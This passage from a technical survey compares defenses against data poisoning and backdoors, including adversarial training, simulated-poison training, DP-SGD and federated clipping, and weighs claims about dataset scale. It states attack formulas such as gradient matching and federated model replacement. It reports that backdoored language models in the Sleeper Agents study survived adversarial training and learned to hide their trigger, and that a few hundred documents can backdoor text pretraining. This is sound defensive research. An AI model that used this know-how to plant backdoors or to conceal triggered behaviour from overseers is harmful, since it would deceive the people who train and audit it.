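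The two studies disagree about r = 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues report that the backdoor nearly vanished, while the supplement by Weng and colleagues reports a 100% attack success rate, with clean accuracy down to 62.8%. A difference in the number of poisoned images could explain this, since adversarial training resists backdoors better at low poison rates. Gao and colleagues used 250 poisoned images. Weng and colleagues used 2,500 if their 5% refers to the whole dataset, but also 250 if it refers to the target class, as it must on ImageNet. The networks and training settings also differed, so the cause remains unclear. Training at this radius lowered accuracy by about 25 points in both studies, which makes it a poor defense even if it stops the backdoor.

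### Filtering before adversarial training

A defender can also take advantage of the fact that patches resist small perturbations. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, use this resistance to find the poisoned images. Their method, A-ABL, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Attack every training image with a small perturbation, r = 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Most clean images change class easily, while a patch usually holds the prediction in place. Remove the images that resist the attack, with a threshold that the method sets automatically from the distribution of the losses.
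3. Train a new network on the remaining images with adversarial training at r = 8/255.

Filtering handles the conspicuous triggers and adversarial training handles the faint ones. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned images, filtering reduced the share of checkerboard poisons to 0.13% and kept 82% of the dataset. It removed almost none of the blended poisons. The next table compares adversarial training alone with the full method on CIFAR-10:

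| Trigger | Attack success, adversarial training alone | Attack success, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch (BadNets) | 100% | 1.3% |
| Patch optimized to activate a network's neurons (Trojan) | 100% | 1.4% |
| Patch on correctly labeled images (CLB) | 99.97% | 0.6% |
| Pattern that differs for each image (IAB) | 99.8% | 6.9% |
| Faint blended picture (Blend) | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Faint pattern that differs for each image (SSBA) | 7.6% | 4.9% |
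| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 3.6% | 3.3% |

Clean accuracy was about 83% either way. Filtering and adversarial training are both necessary even for some triggers that the filter mostly catches. After filtering, 0.32% of the remaining images contained the IAB trigger, but ordinary training on them still produced a backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the success rate to 6.9%.

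Zhao and Wressnegger found similar protection on a traffic-sign dataset and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, exactly the limit in Lukas and Kerschbaum's claim. Four competing defenses that don't use adversarial training generally kept more accuracy, averaging 88% to 91% on CIFAR-10, but each let at least one backdoor succeed more than half the time. To get past A-ABL, an attacker would need a trigger fragile enough to pass the filter at 2/255 but strong enough to survive adversarial training at 8/255, and none of the seven tested triggers did both.

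### Language models that already contain a backdoor

With language models, researchers have mostly used adversarial training to remove existing backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. For adversarial training, they searched for prompts that produced the unwanted behavior without the trigger and trained the model to respond properly to them. The behavior disappeared on those prompts but persisted when the real trigger was present. The model had apparently learned to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts, which makes the backdoor harder to find. As with large patches on images, the search never found the actual trigger, so training did not correct the model's response to it.

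Latent adversarial training instead searches for harmful changes to the model's internal activations, within a set radius, and trains the model to behave well despite them. A small internal change may have the same effect as a trigger whose wording the defender would never guess. In 2024, Casper and colleagues used this method to weaken planted backdoors without knowing the triggers. The same year, Sheshadri and colleagues developed a version that steers the internal changes toward a particular unwanted behavior, and found that it removed backdoors more effectively than training without such changes. The defender still doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to know what behavior to look for.

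These methods all start with a model that has already learned the backdoor and retrain it on data the attacker does not control. The image experiments instead applied adversarial training to the poisoned data itself. Repairing a language model therefore doesn't show whether adversarial training would keep it from learning a backdoor.

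## Training on simulated poisons

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for altered images. A targeted poison changes how the model classifies some other image, so training on the worst version of each image can fail to protect against it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues proposed training on simulated poisons in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). In every batch, the defender makes new poisons aimed at other images in the batch and trains the model to classify all of these images correctly. In their tests, this stopped most targeted attacks and reduced accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training did, but training a network from scratch took about 16 times as long as usual.

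### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker wants the finished model to put a target image t into the wrong class y′. He may alter some training images xᵢ by amounts uᵢ, none larger than r, and he keeps their correct labels yᵢ. His problem is

min over u of Loss(θ*(u), t, y′), where θ*(u) minimizes Σᵢ Loss(θ, xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ)

The second part is the victim's whole training run. An exact solution would require training a new network for every set of poisons the attacker considers, so practical attacks take shortcuts. Gradient matching starts from a network that is already trained and makes this quantity as small as possible:

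1 − cos( ∇Loss(θ, t, y′), average of ∇Loss(θ, xᵢ + uᵢ, yᵢ) over the poisons )

When it is close to zero, a training step that lowers the loss on the poisons also pushes the model toward the wrong answer on the target.

In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker chooses u and the defender chooses the model's parameters, θ. A poisoner also chooses u, but only to change θ, so the attacker and defender are both trying to set the same parameters. The poisons take effect as the model learns to fit them, so an inner loop that only searches for a high loss on each training image simulates a different attack.

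The defender also doesn't know the target. It is a test image, and nothing in the training set identifies it. Geiping and colleagues therefore use ordinary training images as stand-in targets. If xₚ is an image that plays the part of a poison and xₜ is a stand-in target, the defender solves

min over θ of E[ Loss(θ, xₚ + uₚ, yₚ) + Loss(θ, xₜ + uₜ, yₜ) ]

where uₚ and uₜ are the alterations that best serve the attacker against the current model. For targeted poisoning uₜ is zero, and for a backdoor it is the trigger.

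### One training step

The defender approximates this objective batch by batch:

1. Split the batch at random. Each image joins the poison group with probability s, and the others become stand-in targets.
2. Give the stand-in targets malicious labels. Real attackers usually take their poisons from the class into which the target should fall, so the defender can copy them by using the most common label in the poison group.
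3. Run a poisoning attack against the current model for about five steps. It alters the poison group, within radius r, to make the model misclassify the stand-in targets.
4. Restore the true labels of the stand-in targets.
5. Take a normal training step on both groups together.

With s = 0.75, a batch of 128 images contains about 96 simulated poisons and 32 stand-in targets. A real attack that poisons 1% of the data puts about one poison in such a batch. With only five optimization steps, the simulated attack is much cruder than a real one, but it uses far more poisons.

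Step 3 accounts for the extra computation because gradient matching calculates how the gradient changes with each pixel. This takes more work than an ordinary training step, and the defender repeats it several times per batch.

Ordinary adversarial training is the special case of this procedure in which the simulated attacker tries to raise the loss on every image in both groups. Cutout, which pastes a blank square into each image, is another special case, in which the defender skips the search and alters the images by a fixed rule. So are mixup and CutMix, apart from their blended labels.

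This helps explain why augmentation can work against poisoning with almost no downside. Borgnia and colleagues found that mixup and CutMix each cut the success rate of feature collision from 80% to 5% over 20 trials, while two filters left it at 70% and 45%. But a fixed augmentation rule can't adjust when an attacker adapts to it, as their adaptive attack on four-image mixing showed.

### Results on CIFAR-10

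Geiping and colleagues mostly trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. They generally ran 20 trials per attack, each with a new random target and newly trained model. The next table comes from a workshop version of their paper. They used s = 0.75 against targeted poisoning and s = 0.5 against the backdoor. When the victim retrained a pretrained network, the attacker knew that network exactly.

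| Attack | Part of the network that the victim trains | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, simulated poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pretrained start | 75% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Convex Polytope | Last layer only | 90% | 40% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% |

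The two polytope attacks extend feature collision. They surround the target with poisons in the network's internal representation, so a network that puts all the poisons in one class tends to put the target there too. Convex Polytope did best against the defense, though the reported standard errors imply only ten trials. The later version of the paper adds MetaPoison, which simulates many partly trained networks to make poisons that work throughout training. The defense cut MetaPoison's success rate from 69.5% to 10%, but on only ten targets.

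Geiping and colleagues also compared several defenses against feature collision when the victim retrains only the last layer:

| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| DP-SGD, strongest setting | 85% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, r = 8/255 and 16/255 | 5% | 59.0–77.8% |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% |

With 20 trials, the difference between 5% and 10% is a single target, so the test doesn't show which kind of adversarial training resists the attack better. Training on simulated poisons lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it by at least 14. In this setting, simulated-poison training took about five times as long as training without a defense. Training from scratch took 4 hours and 14 minutes with simulated poisons, compared with 16 minutes without a defense.

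The DP-SGD result probably understates how well the defense works, because this version clipped the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's gradient, as in the experiments of Borgnia and colleagues. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) used a standard DP-SGD library with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. In a comparable test, DP-SGD cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 7%, with clean accuracy at 93.9%. A δ of 0.05 is far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee on 50,000 images, so DP-SGD again worked as a defense without providing real privacy.

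Visible patches were harder to defend against. For these, the defender samples possible triggers without optimizing anything. With patches cut from other images, Geiping and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate to about 26%, while two settings of their DP-SGD left it at 50% and 94%. The workshop version had reported a drop from 87% to 13% for patch triggers, but the later version replaced that result. A success rate of about a quarter would still be enough for many attackers, who can often try again with another input.

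### Resistance to adaptive attacks

Geiping and colleagues say that their defense withstands adaptive attacks, and they tested two. In the more effective one, the attacker trains his own network with the same defense and settings, then uses it to compute the poisons. This gives him a better estimate of the gradients or features in the victim's model. The results in the first table include this attack where possible. In the other attack, the attacker also runs the defender's simulated poisoning while optimizing his own poisons. This weakened the attack because the extra randomness made the poisons too hard to optimize.

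These are reasonable attempts, and many papers on poisoning defenses make none. But both use known attacks with a better-informed surrogate network. An attacker could also look for a kind of poison unlike the defender's five-step attack. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin warn that the model may become resistant only to the attack used in training. They didn't test this, and compared their own defense with ordinary adversarial training instead.

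Results can depend heavily on the defender's settings. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin trained with r = 4/255 against poisons with a radius of 16/255, and Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 96% of the time. In the test by Geiping and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training with r = 8/255 or 16/255 held feature collision to a 5% success rate. The two tests used different attacks, so the radius may not fully explain the gap. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin suspect that the poisons are already so close to the worst case that adversarial training barely changes them.

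Training on simulated poisons also requires a radius, and the simulated attack must resemble the real one. Training on small changes to correctly labeled images doesn't prepare a model for a large patch or a changed label. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, develop a separate form of adversarial training for attacks that change labels.

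### Later comparisons

Two later papers reran simulated-poison training and largely confirmed the original results, though not against attacks adapted to it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) trained for 40 epochs, and *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) trained for 80. The table shows attack success, then clean accuracy, for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. EPIC and friendly noise are the two papers' own defenses.

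| Defense | r = 8/255, 40 epochs | r = 16/255, 40 epochs | r = 16/255, 80 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 92.5% | 90% / 92.0% | 75% / 93.5% |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.25 | 4% / 91.5% | 35% / 91.2% | 15% / 93.3% |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.5 | 1% / 90.7% | 10% / 90.6% | 10% / 92.8% |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.75 | 0% / 88.0% | 0% / 88.0% | 0% / 91.3% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7% / 90.9% | 10% / 91.2% | 0% / 90.0% |
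| Friendly noise plus random noise | – | – | 0% / 91.5% |

A larger s gives more protection but lowers accuracy. Longer training recovered much of the lost accuracy, and at s = 0.75 the attack still never succeeded, although Yang and colleagues had found that longer training can help the attacker. In their tests with no defense and r = 8/255, gradient matching succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200. They considered simulated-poison training too slow to test for 200 epochs.

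EPIC drops suspicious images during training. Yang and colleagues found that when a network trains from scratch, only about 8% of the poisons are responsible for the attack's success. The gradients of these poisons have to resemble the target's, which moves them away from the rest of their class. They also start from different images, so they don't form a group of their own. At regular intervals, EPIC picks a sample of images to represent the gradients in each class and assigns every other image to its nearest representative. It then drops any representative with no other image assigned to it. The friendly-noise defense keeps all the images and adds to each one the largest disturbance it can find that leaves the model's prediction roughly unchanged, plus fresh random noise in every epoch.

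Friendly noise and EPIC both take much less time than training on simulated poisons. In the 80-epoch test, training took 37 minutes with friendly noise, 48 minutes with EPIC and four and a half hours with simulated poisons at s = 0.75. On TinyImageNet, training took Yang and colleagues seven hours with simulated poisons at s = 0.5 and one hour with EPIC. Both defenses stopped all ten Bullseye Polytope attacks, but simulated poisons lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5%, while EPIC lowered it only to 57.5%.

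In the 80-epoch test, gradient matching still succeeded 60% of the time against ordinary adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 92.0%. The small loss of accuracy suggests a very small perturbation radius, since Tao and colleagues lost about nine points at 8/255. DP-SGD limited the attack's success rate to 5%, but clean accuracy fell to 75.7%.

EPIC did worse when other researchers tested it. Yang and colleagues had reported that it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 80% to 0% when the victim retrained a whole pretrained network. Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) found in *PUREVQ-GAN* that the same attack succeeded 42% of the time with EPIC and 46% without any defense. With EPIC, gradient matching still succeeded 10% of the time, and a backdoor attack called Narcissus 27%. The settings differ, and Branch and colleagues were promoting a rival defense that cleans the images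 before training. They didn't test simulated-poison training, so its results against Narcissus remain unknown.

JPEG compression also did very well in that comparison, leaving the three attacks at 0%, 0% and 1.8%, with clean accuracy between 90% and 93%. In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also found that JPEG compression often beat both EPIC and friendly noise. If lossy compression is enough to ruin the poisons, a defense achieves little by stopping them. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's defense has a proven guarantee only for alterations of about 2/255, yet it stopped most poisons with a radius of 16/255. They conclude that current attacks probably make little use of their freedom to alter images.

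Stronger poisons may therefore be possible. Yang and colleagues mention that an attacker might defeat EPIC by choosing more carefully which images to alter, but they leave this to future work. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* applies the general idea by using an image generator to synthesize better starting images.

### Averages over random targets

All the success rates for targeted poisoning are averages over randomly chosen targets, and some targets are much easier to poison than others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes and repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.9%, but the attack succeeded every time for 58.7% of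 the 900 combinations of image and class, and less than 40% of the time for 17.4% of them.

The easy targets are mostly images that are hard to classify even without poisoning. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. Among images of planes, attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on the 50 that were classified correctly most often and 93.8% of the time on the 50 that were classified correctly least often. The gap persists with fewer poisons. When the attacker had only 50 poisoned images, attacks on images of dogs succeeded 26% of the time if the image was easy to classify and 66% of the time if it was hard.

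Some of the difference probably has nothing to do with poisoning. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the attacker's answer for 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and class, and an attack on one of those counts as a success even if the poison has no effect. The measure also failed on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching in one test succeeded 66% of the time on the most consistent images and 25% on the least consistent ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which makes the networks' predictions erratic.

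Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by the targets that are hardest to attack. The easiest targets are a more demanding test of a defense, because an attacker who can choose among several targets will prefer them. Neither Geiping and colleagues nor the later comparisons report results for easy targets separately. If one image in ten were still vulnerable despite simulated-poison training, a test with 20 random targets would include no vulnerable images about 12% of the time.

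## How large the test datasets were

Most of the experiments described so far used between 50,000 and 70,000 training records, whereas OpenAI trained its image model CLIP on 400 million captioned images. Lukas and Kerschbaum had such models in mind in 2023 when they wrote that researchers had tested defenses of this kind on at most 100,000 samples, and that their effect on large datasets and models was unknown. They were right about the main studies they named but wrong about the two families of defenses as a whole, because at least four earlier studies had used more data. However, those four studies are weaker evidence about large-scale training than their dataset sizes suggest.

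### What the claim covers

Lukas and Kerschbaum name three works. The first is a DP-SGD study by Hong and colleagues, whose datasets were well below the limit. They trained on Fashion-MNIST (60,000 training images), CIFAR-10 (50,000) and a random 10,000 of the 200,000 shopping records in Purchase-100. The second is *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, in which Geiping and colleagues tested simulated-poison training almost entirely on CIFAR-10.

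The third work, *RAB* (2020), uses randomized smoothing, although Lukas and Kerschbaum call it a variant of adversarial training. It adds random noise to the training data and does not search for the worst alteration, the step that made adversarial training work in the tests of Tao and colleagues. RAB's results are therefore not evidence about adversarial training, whatever the size of its datasets.

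In their introduction, Lukas and Kerschbaum incorrectly make the broader claim that algorithmic defenses in general have only been tested on fewer than 100,000 samples. They count Du, Jia and Song's work on private training among these defenses.

The datasets were small because these tests take a lot of computation. Measuring each success rate for simulated-poison training from scratch took 20 experiments of about eight GPU hours each, or about 160 GPU hours. Lukas and Kerschbaum estimate that training the same kind of network once on ImageNet takes around 100 GPU hours without any defense, so 20 undefended runs would take about 2,000 GPU hours.

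Results on small datasets may also fail to carry over to large ones. Lukas and Kerschbaum saw this with their own defense, which repairs a trained model using a small set of trusted images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, trusted data equal to 1% of the training set was enough to cut the success rate of all six backdoors to 4% or less. On ImageNet, three of the six still worked 20% to 48% of the time, even though 1% is about 25 times as many images. Most backdoors in CLIP also survived, although they were easier to detect. Dataset size may not explain the whole difference, because the CIFAR-10 models learned the backdoor while being trained from scratch and the ImageNet and CLIP models learned it during fine-tuning. Each figure also comes from a single run.

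### Sizes of the centralized tests

The table lists the main tests in which one party held all the training data. For each study, it gives the largest poisoned training set used to test the defense.

| Study | Year | Defense | Training records | Model | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 2020 | Adversarial training | Over 1 million (ImageNet) | Image network | Backdoor |
| Borgnia and colleagues | 2021 | Mixing images, no noise | Over 1 million (ImageNet) | Image network | Targeted |
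| Xu and colleagues | 2021 | Clipping or noise | 560,000 (DBpedia) | BERT, fine-tuned | Backdoor |
| Yang and colleagues | 2022 | Simulated-poison training | Up to 100,000 (Tiny-ImageNet) | Image network | Targeted |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | 2024 | Filtering, then adversarial training | 100,000 (Tiny-ImageNet) | Image network, from scratch | Backdoor |
| Waheed and colleagues | 2025 | DP-SGD | 67,349 (SST-2) | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | Backdoor |
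| Hong and colleagues | 2020 | Clipping and noise | 60,000 (Fashion-MNIST) | Small networks, retrained | Targeted |
| Razmi and colleagues | 2023 | DP-SGD, PATE, label privacy | 60,000 (MNIST) | Small networks, some pretrained | Backdoor |
| *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* | 2026 | DP-SGD with certificates | 60,000 (MNIST) | Pretrained on ImageNet | Any k records |
| Geiping and colleagues | 2021 | Simulated-poison training | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18, from scratch and fine-tuned | Targeted, backdoor |
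| Tao and colleagues | 2021 | Adversarial training | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | Image networks, from scratch | Availability |
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | Adversarial training | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | Image networks, from scratch | Backdoor |
| Ma and colleagues | 2019 | Private linear models | 1,598 (wines) | Ridge regression | Targeted |

Three of these studies exceed 100,000 records, and all three appeared before 2023. (Fowl and colleagues also poisoned ImageNet, but they tried the defenses only on CIFAR-10.)

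The ImageNet test by Weng and colleagues is the largest trial of ordinary adversarial training against a backdoor. In that test, the training made the backdoor stronger.

Borgnia and colleagues added no noise in their ImageNet test, so the test had no privacy guarantee. Lukas and Kerschbaum also cite this work, but list it among methods that clean the data before training, so their claim as they framed it doesn't cover it.

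In a 2021 experiment by Xu and colleagues, either clipping or noise alone removed the backdoor from a BERT model trained on 560,000 DBpedia texts. They tested BERT and two other models on both this dataset and 25,000 film reviews. To push the attack's success rate below 20%, BERT needed the same clipping norm on both datasets, a convolutional network needed tighter clipping on the smaller one, and a bag-of-words model needed tighter clipping on the larger one. The clipping needed therefore showed no consistent trend over a 22-fold increase in data. This is only a rough test of the effect of size, because the datasets also differ in text length, number of categories and poison count, and the experiments varied the clipping norm only in steps of ten.

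The settings that worked in this experiment used little or no noise, as in the ImageNet test by Borgnia and colleagues, so neither experiment provides evidence about training with a useful privacy budget. The largest centralized test with a meaningful ε is still the one by Waheed and colleagues, with 67,349 records.

### Federated learning

Tests in federated learning have used far more data. In federated learning, the records stay with the users. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random sample of users. Each user trains it on their own data and returns the changed parameters, which the server averages to get the next model.

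A malicious user doesn't have to rely on poisoned data. He can prepare a backdoored model θ* and send back an update large enough to survive the averaging. If K users with equal amounts of data take part in a round and the current model is θ, he sends

K · (θ* − θ)

Late in training the honest users' updates are small, so the average is close to θ*. With 24 users in a round, the attacker's update is 24 times as long as the difference between the two models. A natural defense is for the server to clip every update to a maximum length T, so that the attacker can move the average by at most T/24 per round.

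This resembles the clipping step of DP-SGD, but it limits the influence of each user rather than each record. The attack also differs from ordinary data poisoning because the attacker controls the whole update, not just some of the examples used to compute it.

The first tests, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), used user-level clipping and noise. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 users in a single round. Settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did, because the attack depends on an unusually large update.

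*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun et al., 2019) reported more optimistic results on EMNIST, using about 340,000 images of handwritten digits from 3,383 users. With 30 users per round, one of them malicious, clipping updates to a length of 3 cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 5% without affecting accuracy. Adding a little noise helped further when the clipping bound was looser. Even without these defenses, the attack weakened when fewer than 1% of users were malicious.

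Sun and colleagues called their noise "weak" differential privacy. They chose the amount by its effect on the attack and did not account for the privacy loss that accumulates from round to round, so the total ε is very large. Clipping is also vulnerable to the adaptive attack in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), which simulates the honest users' next updates and searches for changes that these updates are unlikely to overwrite. The attack works even with a tight clipping bound and few opportunities to attack, but replacing the average with a more robust rule, such as the median, can stop it.

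### Privacy for users and for records

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) reports the largest of these tests. It compares two forms of differential privacy. In the central form, the server clips each user's update and adds noise to the sum, which protects everything a user contributes. In the local form, each user runs DP-SGD on their own data before sending anything, which protects single records in that data.

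They planted a different backdoor in each dataset. On EMNIST, one white pixel in the corner made the model read any digit as 0. On comments from Reddit, the model learned to complete three sentences about London with words of the attacker's choice. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, the phrase "I feel great" made the model classify a tweet as negative. One malicious user took part in every round. Each cell shows attack success, then accuracy on the main task:

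| | EMNIST | Reddit | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,400 | 51,548 | 660,120 |
| Records | 240,000 | About 21 million | 1.6 million |
| No defense | 88% / 92% | 78–83% / about 20% | 95% / 80% |
| Clipping | 37% / 90% | 60–70% / 20% | 43% / 80% |
| Clipping and weak noise | 16% / 90% | 55–60% / 17% | 35% / – |
| Local privacy | 10% / 62–69% (ε = 3) | 43–55% / 15% (ε = 1.7) | 20% / 58% (ε = 1.9) |
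| Central privacy | 6% / 78% (ε = 3) | 39–50% / 16% (ε = 1.2) | 15% / 55% (ε = 2.2) |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that both forms of differential privacy defend better than clipping or weak noise. Attack success was lowest with central differential privacy on all three datasets, but the comparison with clipping depends on the clipping bound. The 37% attack success for clipping on EMNIST comes from a bound of 5. With a bound of 3, clipping alone limited attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at about 90%. Central differential privacy lowered attack success by one more point, but its accuracy was 12 points lower.

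The results on the two larger datasets give even less reason for confidence. On Reddit, the backdoor still worked 39% to 50% of the time under central privacy. On Sentiment140, attack success fell to 15%, but main-task accuracy fell to 55%, which makes the model useless, since guessing between positive and negative gives about 50%.

The defenses worked less well against more attackers, as in the centralized tests. When 10% of the Reddit users in each round were malicious, the three backdoors still worked 42% to 50% of the time under central privacy. In a version of the EMNIST test with 100 users, ten of them malicious, central privacy cut attack success from 67% to 20% and accuracy from 98% to 82%. If the attackers didn't apply local privacy to their own updates, the backdoor worked better than with no defense, because only the honest users' updates contained noise.

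### How much of the federated data the models saw

The record counts overstate the scale of these tests, because training lasted 300 rounds and only a small sample of users took part in each. On Sentiment140, the server picked about 99 users per round, and the average user has 2.4 tweets, so the model trained on at most about 72,000 of the 1.6 million tweets. That is below the 100,000-sample limit. On Reddit, the server picked about ten users per round with 412 posts each, so the model trained on at most 1.3 million of the 21 million posts. EMNIST was the only dataset where the model trained on nearly all the data, because picking 24 users per round selected each of the 2,400 users three times on average.

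For central differential privacy, the number of users matters more than the number of records, because the guarantee protects all of a user's records as one unit. EMNIST has 2,400 users, and the test by Sun and colleagues has 3,383. Sentiment140 has 660,120, but fewer than 30,000 of them could have taken part in training. None of these tests trained on 100,000 users or more.

The attackers also had far more influence than the privacy budgets in the table cover, because each budget is for one randomly chosen user. Under the theorem of Ma and colleagues, one user can raise an attack's probability of success by a factor of up to about 3.3 at ε = 1.2 (ignoring δ). For an attack to succeed 40% of the time, the unpoisoned model would then have to give the attacker's answer about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that the server picks users at random, in which case a given Reddit user would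 take part 0.06 times on average in 300 rounds. In the experiment, an attacker took part in all 300 rounds, whether it was the same user each time or different ones.

In local privacy, ε covers only one record, while a malicious user controls all of his records and the update as well. Extending the guarantee from one post to a Reddit user's 412 posts would raise ε from 1.7 to about 700, which is too large to guarantee anything. Each private training run also covers only one user's data, which on EMNIST is 100 images, however many users there are.

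Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, showed how much room this leaves. They split MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 among 20 users, two of them malicious, and tried to ruin the shared model's accuracy. This is an availability attack and not a backdoor. The attackers first estimate the honest users' average model, θₑ, by training on their own data. To turn the shared model into some useless model θᵤ, each of them then uploads

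(20 · θᵤ − 18 · θₑ) / 2 = 10 · θᵤ − 9 · θₑ

The attack raised the error rate of Naseri and colleagues' local method from 5% to 89% on MNIST, from 22% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37% to 90% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would give a 90% error rate. The attack worked even when the malicious users clipped their gradients and added noise during their own training, because the method limits each record's gradient but not the size of the final upload.

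The privacy budgets were loose (ε = 13 for the first two datasets and 85 for CIFAR-10), but a stricter record-level budget would not limit the upload either. Multi-Krum, a more robust way of combining updates that averages only those close to many others, gave limited protection. An adaptive version of the attack still pushed the error rate above 60% once 15% of the users were malicious. The study shows a serious weakness, but its datasets are no larger than those in the centralized tests.

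### Three meanings of scale

A test can be large in the number of records in the poisoned training set, the amount of data used to pretrain the model, or the number of model parameters. Waheed and colleagues tested a three-billion-parameter model pretrained on a huge body of text, but their poisoned training set had only 67,349 records, and they applied DP-SGD only to the small set of parameters that LoRA adds. The ImageNet test by Weng and colleagues used more than a million records, but its image network is small by current standards.

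The number of records matters most for the claim of Lukas and Kerschbaum, who consider a company that trains on data scraped from the web. Private fine-tuning limits the influence of the fine-tuning records, but its guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor already in the model because an attacker poisoned the pretraining data.

Pretraining also makes private training look more accurate than it would be from scratch. Razmi and colleagues exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a much stricter privacy budget than in the results Modi and colleagues cite, but they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. A developer who wants to protect the pretraining itself can't count on having a pretrained network to start from.

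Lukas and Kerschbaum fine-tuned clean, pretrained models on poisoned data in their ImageNet and CLIP experiments, because training CLIP once from scratch takes more than 10,000 GPU hours. They list the lack of large models trained from scratch on poisoned data as a limitation of their work.

### The claim in 2023 and in 2026

How well the claim holds depends on the defense:

| Defense | Largest centralized test by 2023 | Largest centralized test by 2026 |
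|---|---|---|
| Clipping or noise without a useful ε | 560,000 records | 560,000 records |
| DP-SGD with a useful ε | 60,000 records | 67,349 records |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Over 1 million records | Over 1 million records |
| Simulated-poison training | Up to 100,000 records | Up to 100,000 records |

The claim was out of date by 2021 for clipping and noise, and by 2020 for ordinary adversarial training, although the large test of adversarial training showed a failure. It was exactly right for simulated-poison training, because Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images. It was also right for centralized private training with a useful guarantee, and still is among the studies covered here. The federated tests exceed the limit only if one counts records rather than the users that central privacy protects.

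Newer studies have used much larger models and better proofs, but not larger poisoned datasets. The second half of the claim, that the effect on large datasets is unknown, is therefore more accurate today than the first half. Even the dataset of Xu and colleagues, with 560,000 texts, is about one seven-hundredth the size of CLIP's training set.

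## Poisoning experiments on web-scale data

Researchers have tested poisoning attacks on far larger datasets than they have used to test DP-SGD with a useful guarantee. In a dataset of 400 million captioned images, 1,000 poisoned images were enough for a targeted attack. In 260 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. More complex backdoors seem to need much more poison. These experiments show how much poison a defense would have to withstand, but none of them tested whether DP-SGD or adversarial training could.

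### Image-text models

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models like CLIP. These models have one network for images and one for captions, trained to give an image and its caption similar representations. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a basketball", and picks the caption whose representation is closest to the photograph's.

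The targeted poisoning attack paired the target image with several captions that mention the attacker's class. The captions have to vary because, with only one, training could fit the poisoned pairs by changing how the model represents that caption instead of the image. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in the Conceptual Captions dataset gave a 40% success rate over 32 models, with 1,000 possible classes. The backdoor attack added a patch covering less than 1% of the picture to 300 images, or 0.01% of the dataset, and succeeded 50% of the time.

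They also kept the number of poisons fixed and varied the amount of clean data. Training enough models to measure success rates would have required too much compute, so they measured how much adding the patch to two images increased the similarity of the model's representations of them. With 300 poisoned images, the effect was about the same whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, the effect stayed about the same up to 1 million images but weakened at 2 and 3 million. Clean data therefore dilutes the poison somewhat, but this is noticeable only when the attacker has barely enough poisoned images. Dilution may also have weakened the targeted attack on another dataset, where 15 poisons among 15 million pairs succeeded only 20% of the time, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

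At least one other kind of defense has been tested at this size. *CleanCLIP* (2023) repairs a poisoned image-text model by training it further, and its experiments used the same 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned.

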